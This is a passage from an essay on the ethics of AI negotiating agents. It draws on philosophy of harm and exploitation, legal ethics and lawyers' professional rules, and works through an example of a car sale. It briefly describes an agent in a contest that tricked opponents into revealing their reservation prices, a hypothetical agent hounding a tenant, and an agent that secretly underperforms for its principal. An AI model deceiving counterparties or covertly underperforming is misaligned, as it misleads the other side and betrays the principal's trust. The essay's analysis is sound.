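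In an early article, the philosopher Joel Feinberg noted that an earthquake causes harm in the ordinary sense, but argued that harm in the usual legal sense requires a person to invade someone's interests. His book *Harm to Others* (1984) narrowed the legal sense further, defining harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Feinberg held that a person who freely consents to something is generally not wronged by it, provided that nobody has deceived or coerced them. On this view, the buyer who knowingly agrees to pay $7,600 suffers a setback relative to the equal split, but no harm. If the buyer agreed because the agent had hidden an accident, the same price would be a harm.

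John Stuart Mill took this view of competition before Feinberg. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that a person with a legitimate aim often "necessarily and therefore legitimately causes pain or loss to others". His examples in the final chapter, *Applications*, include people who succeed in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination and benefit from other people's disappointment. Mill held that the losers have no legal or moral right to protection from this kind of suffering, and that society should step in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

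Mill's reason was that people in general do better when competitors can pursue their aims without worrying about these losses. A discussion in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) reads him as accepting that competition always does harm in some sense, so defenders of markets must show that the good consequences usually outweigh the harm. This differs from Feinberg's position, though both permit the $7,600 sale. The seller's agent has nothing to justify if the loss isn't a harm, but if it is a harm excused by the general benefits of competition, one can ask whether those benefits exist in a particular kind of negotiation.

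The benefits of haggling over a car are less obvious than those in Mill's examples. An examination can put more capable people into a job, and competition between shops can lower prices, but moving $800 from a buyer to a seller does neither. The better argument for allowing haggling is that people need to be free to set their own terms, and that a court or a developer would struggle to check how every surplus is divided. This supports a general permission to bargain, but it doesn't show that each additional dollar an agent wins does any good.

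English judges took a similar view of competitive losses in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889). Shipowners had formed an association to control the shipping of tea from certain Chinese ports, and they cut their prices and offered customers incentives to drive out rivals. One rival, the Mogul company, sued. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim, describing the association's conduct as a "war of competition" in its own trade. The members intended no harm to Mogul beyond what winning the tea cargoes required. Casebriefs, which summarises cases for law students, says that even severe and selfish competition gives a rival no claim unless it involves dishonesty, intimidation or similar illegality.

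In 1891 the House of Lords agreed that Mogul had no right to sue the association of rival shipowners. But according to a case note on *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, the majority also thought that the association's members could not have enforced their agreement against one another. A British court would now treat such an association as an unlawful cartel. A rival would lose just as much today, so whether the loss counts as a wrong depends on rules that a legislature can change.

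Modern legal philosophers often explain these cases in terms of rights. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, quotes Arthur Ripstein's example of a mousetrap maker who loses customers to a better design but never had a right to keep them. Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes. A faster swimmer can win the prize without entering the others' lanes, and Dworkin called their loss "bare competition harm".

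Cornell agrees that most competitive losses wrong nobody, but argues that someone can be wronged without having any right violated. In Florida in the 1970s, a property company called Lehigh gave potential buyers free accommodation while they viewed its land. Leroy Azar, a former employee, recognised its customers by the sales literature they carried and persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him. The customers had a legal right to cancel within three days, so Lehigh had no right to keep them. A court still found that Azar had unlawfully interfered with its business. Cornell thinks that Lehigh had a personal grievance, and that false advertising can also wrong an honest competitor even though the rule against it protects the public. If Cornell is right, an agent can't rule out having wronged someone just by checking a list of each person's rights.

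Most of these examples concern rivals, however, whereas the buyer of the car is a counterparty. The buyer's complaint is weaker than a rival's in one respect, because the buyer agreed to the price and could have refused it, while a rival never agreed to lose customers. But competition between sellers usually gives buyers better terms, so a rival's loss has a benefit that the buyer's loss may lack. *Mogul* shows that a trader may take business from another trader, but it doesn't settle how much a trader may take from a customer who has nowhere else to go.

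### When a deal helps both sides and is still unfair

The case of the desert hiker tests the view that only wrongs count. The trader tells no lies and uses no force, and the hiker gladly agrees to pay $1,000 for the water. Most people still think the trader does something wrong. Philosophers call this *exploitation*, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote one of the main books on the subject in 1996, argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative.

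It is hard to say what makes such a deal unfair. The obvious standard is an equal split of the surplus, but by that standard the hiker in the desert is exploiting the trader. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the trader, a price of $1,000 gives the hiker 99.9% of the surplus.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more general way to divide a surplus, which is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have with no deal. In the car sale, a price of $7,600 gives $1,600 × $400 = 640,000, and a price of $6,800 gives $800 × $1,200 = 960,000. The product is highest at $7,000, at 1,000,000. If each side values every dollar equally, the Nash solution is the equal split. But it takes the reservation prices as given. The encyclopedia gives the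 example of a traveller who needs money after a burglary and would now sell a phone for $100, although it might fetch as much as $1,000 with more time to find a buyer. Desperation lowers the traveller's reservation price, and so lowers the Nash price, but that hardly makes the lower price fair.

Wertheimer instead compared the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If similar cars would sell for $7,500 in that market, the buyer who pays $7,600 has overpaid by $100, not $600. If they would sell for $7,800, the buyer has got a bargain, despite receiving only a fifth of the surplus. The test also explains the desert case, since competing water sellers would soon bring the price down to a few dollars.

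Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer's test looks only at the transaction, so it ignores whether the buyer is rich or poor. The philosopher Ruth Sample objected that the test is too conservative because it takes competitive markets as the standard of fairness. The test also seems too strict about information and pressure. People may fairly profit from knowledge they spent time and money acquiring, and someone who forgot to bring lunch can't complain about having to buy a sandwich. For an AI agent, the test is practical when many similar goods are on sale, but it gives little help with a one-off item such as the broken folding bike in Anthropic's office market.

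The *non-worseness claim* is a separate challenge that applies whichever test one uses. The seller has no duty to sell the car, so keeping it would be permissible. A sale at $7,600 leaves the buyer better off than no sale, the buyer consents, and nobody else suffers. According to this argument, selling at that price therefore can't be morally worse than keeping the car. Wertheimer set out the argument in 1996 but did not accept it, and most philosophers of exploitation doubt it too.

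Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that the claim confuses two meanings of "worse". An outcome can be better overall even if the act that produced it was wrong. Faraci's example is an employer who pays a desperate worker too little to live on but could easily afford more. The worker is better off with the job, but this doesn't answer a complaint about fairness. Nobody would accept a defence of forced labour on the grounds that the workers gained from it. Faraci therefore thinks it reasonable to say both that the employer acts wrongly and that outsiders shouldn't cause the employer to withdraw the job.

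The distinction between parties to a deal and outsiders is useful for AI agents, which are not clearly either. A seller who is free to choose any price can't defend $7,600 just by saying that the buyer would be worse off without a sale, because the seller could also have charged $7,000. But if an agent's principal has told it to accept no less than $7,600, it can only sell at that price or refuse to sell, and refusing would leave the buyer $400 worse off. The non-worseness claim is therefore more persuasive as a defence of the agent than of the principal. It is less persuasive when the principal has only said "get a good price", because the agent then has some choice about how hard to push.

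A developer that wanted to protect buyers would do better to limit the price than to have its agents refuse unfair deals. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument about rescuers. If the law forbids the only available rescuer from charging an exorbitant fee, the rescuer may do the job for a reasonable one. The car's seller would still gain from a sale at $7,000, so a limit at that price needn't prevent the deal. The limit would fail if the seller had another buyer willing to pay $7,600 or switched to another company's agent.

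### What a rule against wrongs gains, and what it leaves open

An agent can obey a rule against wronging anyone, but not a rule against leaving anyone worse off. It can tell the buyer the truth and follow the seller's lawful instructions whether the final price is $6,800 or $7,600. It also doesn't have to guess what a weaker agent would have charged. If harmlessness means not wronging anyone, it doesn't require an agent to bargain badly for its principal.

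On this reading, "harmless" no longer gives the agent much guidance on its own. The agent also needs a theory of fair dealing to determine what a counterparty can claim, and the candidate theories differ. Mill rules out only fraud, treachery and force, so the trader in the desert could charge $1,000. Cornell's account adds public rules, such as those on advertising, whose breach can wrong a particular person. Wertheimer's adds a limit on the price itself, at least where the seller profits from a buyer's ignorance or desperation.

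The shortest list of harms may not be the right one for a developer. Mill and Feinberg were mainly asking when the state may restrict people's freedom, and they had reason to keep the answer narrow. A company deciding how its own product behaves isn't using the state's power to punish, and it can hold its agents to a higher standard than the criminal law does. But it also has to consider the principal, who may have chosen the agent because it drives a hard bargain.

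An agent must be able to apply any higher standard with the information it has. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that on the leading accounts of fairness, most transactions are probably unfair to somebody, and usually neither side can tell who has gained too much. He would call a deal exploitative only if the person who gains unfairly also believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other side. The seller's agent at $7,600 may not know whether the buyer's limit is $8,000 or $7,650. If it promised to split the difference between the two sides' stated limits, a buyer could claim a limit of $7,000 and get the car for $6,500. Rules about tactics, such as those binding lawyers and brokers, are easier to follow because an agent knows what it has said and done. Rules about price work best when the agent can see both the going rate and the buyer's lack of alternatives, as the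 trader in the desert can.

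## Why may an advocate act against an opponent's interests?

Mill, Feinberg and Wertheimer asked what anyone may do to a counterparty. Lawyers have long claimed a further permission to treat a client's opponent in ways that would be wrong if they were acting for themselves. If that claim is sound and extends to software, a company could answer complaints about its negotiating agent by pointing to the agent's role as an advocate.

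Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, use the term *role morality* for the obligations and permissions that come with a social role. Most people accept that parents may favour their own children over other people's. Lawyers keep their clients' secrets and may help a client defeat someone with a worthier cause. The historian Thomas Macaulay questioned this, asking how a lawyer in a wig could do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it wicked to do for an empire.

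According to the usual account of the lawyer's role, which philosophers call the *standard conception*, lawyers pursue the client's lawful interests with zeal, don't judge whether the client's aims are good, and are exempt from moral criticism for having helped. The exemption is the hardest of these to defend, because someone can work hard for one side and still share the blame for the result.

### One client in all the world

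In 1820, Henry Brougham defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords, where George IV's government was trying to dissolve his marriage to her on grounds of adultery. Brougham told the Lords that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client", and must save that client whatever torment or destruction this brings on others, even if it throws the country into confusion. This was also a threat, because Brougham knew that the king had secretly married a Catholic years earlier, and revealing it could have endangered the king's title to the throne.

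American lawyers still quote the speech, though their professional codes now use more restrained language. Colorado Lawyer (2026) treats zeal as subject to a wider ethical framework. But Luban (2020), in *Fiduciary Legal Ethics, Zeal, and Moral Activism*, points out that lawyers still face no discipline for doing everything the law allows for a client, however ruthless.

Brougham described the duty without explaining why the people it harms should accept it. Charles Fried argued in 1976 that morality lets us favour our friends over strangers, as long as we don't violate the strangers' rights. He saw a lawyer as a friend for a special purpose, who adopts the client's interests as their own and so may favour the client too. If the legal system then produces a bad result, Fried wrote, "the wrong is wholly institutional", and the lawyer has done nothing personally wrong.

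Critics attacked almost every step of Fried's argument. One replied that if you adopt a friend's interests as your own, you also become responsible for them. William Simon, a legal scholar, observed that this friend usually charges a fee, and said that Fried had defined prostitution. Moorhead and Cahill-O'Callaghan later compared lawyers' values with their zeal, and their data fit the suspicion that more zealous lawyers care more about themselves than about their clients. But Luban has seen law students become intensely involved in the lives of the asylum seekers and domestic violence victims they represent, so the kind of bond Fried described does exist.

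Friendship is a poor model for an AI agent, even if it suits lawyers. In Anthropic's office market, Claude agents represented both the buyer and the seller in the same sale, and a friend to one side would not normally bargain just as hard for the other.

Another defence is that lawyers serve their clients' *autonomy*, their ability to choose and pursue their own ends. People have a right to pursue their aims up to the limits of the law, but the law is too obscure for most of them to do so alone. A lawyer who helps them serves their autonomy even if the lawyer feels no affection for them or dislikes what they choose. This argument applies fairly well to software, since an agent could explain a tenancy agreement or contest a fine for someone who would otherwise give up. It is weaker when the client is a company because, as Luban and Wendel point out, a corporation doesn't have the human dignity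 that makes a person's choices worth protecting. Some of the largest users of negotiating agents are corporations such as Walmart.

### What a role cannot rename

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. When they sued, the manufacturer's lawyers questioned them before trial about their sexual practices and hygiene, and asked for the names of their past partners. The official reason was that something else might have caused the infections. The judge allowed the questions, and many of the women dropped their cases. According to Luban and Wendel, everyone understood that the real purpose of the questions was to show the women what they would face in open court.

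Luban and Wendel argue that the lawyers can't describe their conduct as only defending their client's autonomy, because they defended it *by* humiliating injured people. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum argued more generally in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a social practice can create new descriptions of an act, but the old descriptions still apply. Without baseball nobody could hit a home run, and without a legal system nobody could take a deposition. But a batter who hits a home run through a neighbour's window has also broken a window.

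Sometimes a role changes whether an act is wrong, as when a surgeon cuts someone open. But the surgeon has the patient's consent and acts for the patient's benefit. The lawyers in the Dalkon Shield case had neither justification, so they needed a separate reason for subjecting the women to their questions.

The same test applies to an agent's log. If an agent messages a grieving tenant forty times in one night, its log may record this as "following up on an offer", but the agent has also hounded the tenant. Applbaum's argument has less force against the agent that sells the car for $7,600. That agent asked for more than its principal would have accepted, and most people think anyone may do that when selling their own car. An agent needs its role to justify its conduct only when that conduct would look wrong without the role.

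### Does a partisan contest find the truth?

The system in which advocates work might provide a separate reason. If each side presents its best case and attacks the other's, a judge can decide better than if the lawyers held back, and people can defend their rights against powerful opponents. The loser's suffering is then a downside of an arrangement that protects everybody.

In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), Monroe Freedman based this defence on American constitutional law and took it further than most lawyers would. He held that the rights to due process and to counsel require defence lawyers to put their clients first, even before candour to the court. In 1966 he had argued that a lawyer should let a criminal defendant testify even when the lawyer knows the testimony will be false. Three federal judges, including future Chief Justice Warren Burger, filed disciplinary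 complaints against him.

Luban named the argument the *adversary system excuse* because the excuse is only as good as the system. He accepts that hearing both sides helps a judge settle questions of law, where the arguments are out in the open. But on questions of fact, an advocate's job includes hiding damaging information and casting doubt on truthful witnesses. Nobody can measure how often this misleads the court, because when it succeeds, the truth stays hidden. Luban and Wendel suggest imagining a choice between two jobs. No sensible person would decide by hiring one lawyer to argue for each job and letting both lawyers suppress important facts.

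Luban concludes that the adversary system has a weak, practical justification, and that a weak justification can't excuse serious harm. Defenders can reply that a trial shouldn't be compared to a private decision, because the parties to a trial already disagree and neither trusts the other to investigate. This reply seems right about criminal trials, where the defendant's opponent is the state, which has the police on its side. It is less persuasive in a civil case between a manufacturer and the people its product injured.

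Neither version of the truth defence does much to justify an agent acting against the buyer's interests when it sells a car. The two sides aren't helping anyone discover the car's true price, and no judge will weigh their arguments. The defence fits a parking appeal, in which an official has to decide what happened.

### Legal rights and everything else the law can yield

W. Bradley Wendel, Luban's co-author, bases his argument on disagreement rather than truth. People in a free society disagree about what is good and fair, but they still have to settle disputes about things like product safety. Laws and courts let them reach a settlement everyone can live with. If lawyers served only clients whose aims they approved of, they would reopen questions the law had closed and impose their own morals on people who never agreed to them. Wendel therefore holds that the law gives lawyers an *exclusionary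 reason*, a reason not to weigh the moral merits at all. A referee awarding a penalty similarly ignores which team deserves to win. Wendel considers the duty strong but not absolute.

This defence also restricts lawyers, because they owe fidelity to the law rather than to the client's wishes. A client is entitled to a lawyer's help only with legal entitlements. Wendel borrows an example from a book about the collapse of Enron, in which a company needs a duck on its accounts but has only a dog. The rules define a duck by its yellow feet, white covering and orange beak, so the company paints the dog and its accountants certify it as a duck. A lawyer who helps with this follows the wording of the rules but undermines the institution that justified the lawyer's role.

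The philosopher Tim Dare (2004) draws a similar distinction in *Mere-Zeal, Hyper-Zeal and the Ethical Obligations of Lawyers*. A lawyer with *mere-zeal* pursues the client's legal rights, while one with *hyper-zeal* pursues every advantage the law can be used to gain, whether or not the client has a right to it. The manufacturer of the Dalkon Shield had a right to argue that something else caused the infections, but no right to shame its opponents into giving up, even though the rules of pre-trial questioning made that possible. Luban recalls a litigation partner who began her defense of any lawsuit by filing a counterclaim as a warning, and who thought it naive to ask whether the counterclaim needed some basis.

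Dare's distinction is useful in disputes, where a claim's legal merits can be separated from its nuisance value, but much less useful in haggling. The car's seller has a legal right to refuse $6,800 but no legal right to receive $7,600, so nearly everything a negotiating agent wins is an advantage rather than an entitlement. A strict reading of mere-zeal would leave the agent with almost nothing to do in a price negotiation, while a loose reading would allow any lawful bargaining.

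Simon thought that lawyers should take direct responsibility for justice. In 1978 he wanted their personal convictions to guide how far they went for a client. He later abandoned that proposal and argued in *The Practice of Justice* (1998) that lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice in the particular case, judged mainly by its legal merits. Under that standard, the Dalkon Shield lawyers would have had to ask whether their questions made a correct verdict more likely. Wendel replies that people need law because they disagree about justice. He and Alice Woolley add that nobody can sustain constant moral scrutiny of clients through a working life. An AI agent wouldn't tire of that scrutiny, but if it has heard only its own principal's story, it is badly placed to judge who deserves to win.

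Luban rejects these arguments as reasons to stop making moral judgements. He holds that a person who takes on a role remains a moral agent, and that words like "loyalty" and "trust" don't show that a client's interests outweigh the harm to others. He calls them "magic solving words" when people use them as premises, because the dispute is about how far loyalty goes. Under his alternative, *moral activism*, a lawyer may decline to take a lawful step that would seriously and unjustifiably hurt someone else.

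### Competition as a licence with a purpose

Bargaining agents are more like traders than trial lawyers. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath explains why markets permit conduct that would be antisocial elsewhere, and his explanation also implies limits on that conduct.

Heath begins with two subway riders who would each like to leave a newspaper on the seat. If both take their papers away, each gets a payoff of 2 from the ride. If both litter, each gets 1. Each is still tempted to litter whatever the other does, so a moral rule against littering leaves both better off. Competitions are designed to put people in the same situation. When one runner trains for three hours a day, the others must do so too. If they all train equally, the most talented runner still wins, so the runners would be better off if nobody trained.

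Society encourages competition because other people benefit. Spectators see better races, and customers get lower prices when shops undercut one another. People can also judge from market prices how scarce things are. These benefits to outsiders justify the contest, so they determine which tactics are allowed. Athletes may train but not take drugs, because drugs damage their health, although both pose the same dilemma for rivals. Athletes also may not have a rival attacked, as an associate of the skater Tonya Harding did in 1994 when he arranged for a competitor to be struck on the knee.

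Heath later developed this into a general ethics of business, which Mejia and Mass (2024) review in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*. Heath permits setting a price to suit yourself but excludes exploiting an *information asymmetry*, where one side knows something important that the other doesn't. The car's seller may ask for $7,600 but may not profit from the buyer's ignorance of a hidden accident. Taken literally, the exclusion would also forbid ordinary haggling, since each side benefits when the other doesn't know its reservation price. It more plausibly applies to facts about the goods, because buyers who can't trust those facts may leave the market.

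In Vaccaro and colleagues' contest, one agent tricked opponents into revealing their reservation prices. On Heath's view, this looks more like the attack on the knee than like training. The agent gained by disabling the other negotiator, and outsiders did not benefit.

Heath notes that when only two people can trade, they can settle on almost any price that benefits both, if one believes it is the other's final offer. For the car, that means any price between $6,000 and $8,000. If a second seller arrives with a similar car and the same reservation price, each seller can win the sale by undercutting the other, so the price falls towards $6,000. This hurts the sellers but benefits the buyer, who is outside their competition. Heath has this sort of outside benefit in mind, and no outsider obviously gains when there is only one seller.

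Heath says that sellers with power over the price should show restraint. Mejia and Mass object that most sellers have some such power, because of a brand or a convenient location, and that he doesn't explain how much restraint they owe. They also think he gives too much weight to efficiency, because he would allow a lie to a customer unless such lies damaged trust so badly that people stopped trading. In their view, the customer has a complaint even if the market is unaffected. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that his approach permits significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market, and Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, denies that it applies to real markets at all. These objections don't refute his main point, that a permission to compete has to come from the purpose of the competition.

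Heath also explains why an agent may have less freedom than its principal. What is merely permitted for a boss becomes obligatory for an employee once the boss delegates it. The car's owner may take $500 off the price for a buyer they like, but an agent told to get the best price may not give away the owner's money. The obligation covers only healthy competitive tactics, so an order to conceal the accident would not bind the agent.

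### Do the defences cover an AI agent?

None of these writers set out a full list of conditions, but their arguments depend on several.

| Condition | Why the defences need it |
|---|---|
| A comparable opponent | A judge hears both sides at their best only if both have able advocates |
| A neutral judge or a working market | Something must turn one-sided effort into a sound verdict or a useful price |
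| Enforced rules | Competitors who hold back voluntarily lose to those who don't |
| A person who answers for misconduct | A limit on zeal means little if nobody pays for crossing it |
| Freedom to withdraw | Advocates who don't judge a client's aims can still decline to serve them |

Agents could make opponents more equal. Few drivers would hire a lawyer over a parking fine, but many could use an agent, and in Anthropic's market the price effects nearly cancelled out when both sides had the better model. But people with the weaker model in that market got worse prices and didn't notice. Courts tolerate large differences between lawyers, so inequality alone can't disqualify an agent, though a very wide gap may change what the agent is allowed to do.

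Even human lawyers often negotiate without a neutral judge. Perschbacher, in *Regulating Lawyers' Negotiations*, reports that only 6% of cases filed in US federal courts in 1982 ended in a trial, and that negotiation had nothing like the body of law that governs litigation. Arguably the judge still influences cases that never reach court, because lawyers settle with a possible trial in mind. A car sale has no such judge and has to rely on the market. Agents might help here, because software can ask twenty dealers for a price in the time a person takes to call one. But an agent can also exploit the lack of a market. Perschbacher describes a buyer's lawyer who knows that a failing business has no other likely buyers, and who delays until the price drops from $90 million to $45 million. Software loses almost nothing by waiting, and in Liang and Xu's experiments patience affected the split of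 the surplus more than any other trait.

Heath observes that athletes don't give up steroids for the good of the sport, so sports need drug tests. Negotiating agents need similar checks. Entrants in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest wrote harsher instructions for the second round, even though harshness often failed to help them. In some ways software is easier to police than people. It can keep a complete transcript, and a developer who finds a bad tactic can change every copy of the agent at once, while a bar association disciplines lawyers one at a time. But someone has to read the transcripts, and most counterparties will never see a reason to ask for them.

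It is also less clear who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Unlike a lawyer, the agent has no licence to lose. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Comet case suggests that the user is responsible, and principals are often liable for what their human agents do, so a victim may still have somebody to sue. But the user may have asked only for a good price and never seen the messages, while the developer shaped the agent's habits without knowing about the sale. Fried's claim that the wrong is wholly institutional becomes more tempting when each can blame the other, but it also becomes less acceptable.

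*The adversary system excuse* (Luban, 2009) opens with a speaker who insists that "the lawyer is a technician" with no duty to believe or disbelieve the client. Luban rejects this as a description of lawyers, who can't switch off their moral agency. It may be a fair description of current AI agents. If so, an agent has no conscience to override and can't take the blame, so the moral responsibility stays with the people who build and instruct it.

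The last safeguard is the lawyer's freedom to withdraw. In most American states, lawyers who find a client's plan repugnant may try to change the client's mind, and Luban thinks they must. If that fails, they have to either withdraw or carry on at full strength. Luban doubts that good lawyers always follow this rule. He describes a friend, a mergers lawyer, who found that the other side had drafted a contract with a mistake that hugely favoured the friend's client. The client would never have agreed to correct it, so the friend corrected it without telling the client, and Luban approves. Other lawyers are divided when the friend puts the case to them, but almost none of them would correct a mistake in a court record that cut a poor defendant's sentence from sixty months to six.

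An AI agent can decline a task more easily than a lawyer can, because it has no fees or career to lose. This protects the counterparty only a little if the principal can open another app and try again. But if most people rely on the same few models, a refusal trained into one of them could shut out everyone with a certain kind of case, whereas a client refused by one lawyer can find another. Wendel's worry about advocates imposing their morals then applies to a handful of companies. Quietly bargaining badly to spare the other side would be worse for the principal than an open refusal. A seller whose agent declines to ask for $7,600 can look for another agent or make the call in person, but won't know to do so if the agent secretly settles for $6,800.

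## What may lawyers and brokers do to the other side?

Even when lawyers do all they can for a client, they have to follow rules about how to treat the other side. So do estate agents and stockbrokers. Contract law applies to anyone who makes a deal, and a buyer can usually cancel a contract obtained by fraud, whether a person or software wrote the messages. Nobody wrote the professional rules with software in mind, but they spell out in unusual detail what people who represent one side may do to the other.

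### What a negotiating lawyer may say

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, publishes Model Rules that become binding when a state adopts them. Rule 4.1 covers what lawyers tell people other than their clients. California was the last state to adopt a version of it, in November 2018, according to Hendlin's *The New Rule 4.1 "Truthfulness in Statements to Others"*. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), which follows the ABA's text closely, bars a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law" to anyone else. The lawyer must also reveal a material fact if silence would assist the client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it.

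An official comment on the rule narrows what counts as a fact. By convention, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or what a party says it would accept to settle a claim, as statements of material fact. The same goes for the existence of an undisclosed principal, so a lawyer can usually buy land without revealing that a large developer wants it. Todd, in an ethics column for the bar in Washington, D.C., writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile". The wording is stricter in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct, where *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* leaves out the word "material", so a lie about a minor fact can break it too.

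The ABA's ethics committee explained the exemption in its 2006 Formal Opinion 06-439. The committee's opinions are advice, but state regulators often follow them. Thomas Spahn, a lawyer who summarised the opinion, lists its examples. A party may insist on $200 when it would take $150. An employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee while knowing that it will cost $20. A lawyer may say that a client doesn't wish to pay more than $50, but may not say that the client's board has formally rejected any higher figure if it hasn't.

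The last two statements put the same pressure on the other side, since both suggest that $50 is the limit, but a board vote either happened or didn't. John Sherrill's *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (Eastern District of New York, 2018) quotes the committee's test, which is whether the listener would reasonably take the statement as fact or as an expression of the speaker's state of mind. In the car sale, a lawyer could say "my client won't take less than $7,500" even though the seller would accept $6,000, but could not say that the seller's bank has refused to release the car for less than $7,500.

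Direct questions are harder. Perschbacher borrows a case in which a client has told a lawyer to accept any settlement under $100,000, and the opponent asks whether the client would pay $90,000. A truthful yes ends any chance of paying less. Under the 2006 opinion, the lawyer could probably answer that the client isn't willing to pay that much, because the answer concerns the client's willingness. Saying "I have no authority to go that high" looks more like the invented board vote, because it misreports an instruction the client gave. Yet a 1974 handbook for public-interest lawyers, which Perschbacher quotes, recommended claiming to lack authority to compromise as a standard tactic.

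The American Bar Association gave its clearest explanation of why some false statements are acceptable when it considered mediators, who help two sides settle without representing either. In *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), its committee decided that a lawyer acting as a mediator may not tell one side that "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" when the mediator knows that it isn't. A lawyer for a party could say much the same thing without breaking the rules. People expect an opponent's lawyer to exaggerate and discount what they hear, but they have no reason to discount what a neutral person tells them. This reversed the committee's 2006 view that mediators should face no stricter standard than advocates. The committee added that it doesn't encourage advocates to make such false statements, even though the rules don't forbid them.

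The exemption therefore assumes that the listener knows the speaker is working for the other side. This doesn't settle whether an AI agent should use it, but an agent that a buyer mistakes for a neutral information service would be closer to the mediator's position than to the advocate's. The parties also cannot widen the exemption by agreeing to tolerate lies. Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 06-439* explains that the committee held that people protected by Rule 4.1 cannot waive that protection, either openly or just by joining a mediation.

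### What a lawyer may leave unsaid

Lawyers have much more freedom to stay silent than to make false statements. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's comments, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell an opponent relevant facts. But a half-truth can count as a false statement, and so can an omission that misleads as much as a lie would.

Daniel McAuliffe, writing in the State Bar of Arizona's magazine in 2007, compared two ABA opinions that show how uncertain this boundary is. In one, a lawyer was negotiating over a claim after the legal deadline for suing had passed. The committee saw no ethical duty to tell the other side, as long as the lawyer didn't misstate the facts that would show the claim was too late. In the other, a plaintiff had died before the case settled, and the committee held that hiding the death amounted to a false statement. McAuliffe complained that the committee barely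 explained why. The two cases may differ because the opponent could work out the missed deadline from the dates, but would naturally assume from the lawyer's negotiating that the plaintiff was still alive.

Courts enforce the rule that lawyers must disclose a client's death. Perschbacher cites a federal court in Michigan that cancelled a settlement in 1983 because the plaintiff's lawyer had not told the other side that the plaintiff was dead. McAuliffe concluded from such cases that a settlement a court may later set aside isn't worth much to the client, so a lawyer tempted to stay silent should discuss that risk with the client first.

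In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that defence lawyers might have had no duty to tell the person suing their client about his dangerous medical condition. David Spaulding, aged 20, had sued after being injured in a car crash. A doctor working for the defence found a swelling in his main artery that Spaulding's own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers didn't tell him and settled the case for $6,500. Spaulding learned of the condition about two years later and had surgery. The court upheld an order reopening the settlement because Spaulding had legally been a minor, so a judge had needed to approve the deal, and the judge had approved it without knowing about the swelling.

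The ABA's present rules would let a lawyer break a client's confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death, but they don't require it. The omission in Spaulding's case could have killed him, which is far worse than overpaying for a car. A rule based on the size of the harm would have addressed that kind of omission before it addressed prices.

### Pressure and the opponent's mistakes

Lawyers can also hurt an opponent without deceiving them. The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4* forbids tactics that have "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden" someone. It also forbids methods of gathering evidence that violate that person's legal rights.

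The wording leaves a large loophole, because a lawyer needs only one other substantial purpose. The lawyers in the Dalkon Shield case had an official medical reason for their intrusive questions, and a negotiator who stalls can usually claim to be hoping for a better price. According to a comment in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (1985), a lawyer must put the client's interests ahead of other people's *interests* but may not disregard their *rights*.

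The same rule covers documents that arrive by accident. A lawyer who knows or should know that an opponent sent an email or file by mistake must promptly notify the sender. Lawyers don't have to search for hidden data in files they receive. The Nebraska Judicial Branch notes that the rule leaves open whether the recipient must also return the document. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.4* goes further. A lawyer who knows before reading a document that it was sent by mistake must not read it, and must follow the sender's instructions about returning or destroying it. Under that rule, a seller's lawyer who received a private note saying the buyer would pay $8,000 could not use it to set the price. Under the ABA's version, the lawyer would have to notify the sender, but the rule itself doesn't require the lawyer to disregard the figure.

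Opponents also make mistakes in the deal itself. An injured person's lawyer in New Mexico asked an insurer for $10,000 and was offered $1,400. After the lawyer threatened to sue, a cheque for $14,000 arrived. In the State Bar of New Mexico's *Advisory Opinion 1987-11* (1987), the ethics committee thought it obvious that the insurer had added a zero, since the cheque was larger than the lawyer's demand. The committee disliked the insurer's habit of sending cheques for amounts the client had already refused, but still told the lawyer to point out the error. It relied on a 1986 ABA opinion, which held that a client has no right to take unfair advantage of a *scrivener's error*, a slip in writing down what the parties agreed.

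California's ethics committee seems to have reached the opposite view. Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Need Not Alert Opposing Counsel To Error* (2013) reports that a lawyer has no ethical duty to mention an opponent's drafting mistake if the lawyer did nothing to cause it, though the lawyer may sometimes have to withdraw if the client forbids any mention of it. An earlier draft of the opinion, the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, contrasts this with a lawyer who deceitfully changes the contract and then keeps quiet. Colorado's guidance falls somewhere in between. *Lawyers' Duty to Disclose Mistakes in Commercial Closing* (1989) considers an undeniable error in the other side's settlement statement and concludes that a lawyer may be permitted or required to reveal it, depending on the facts.

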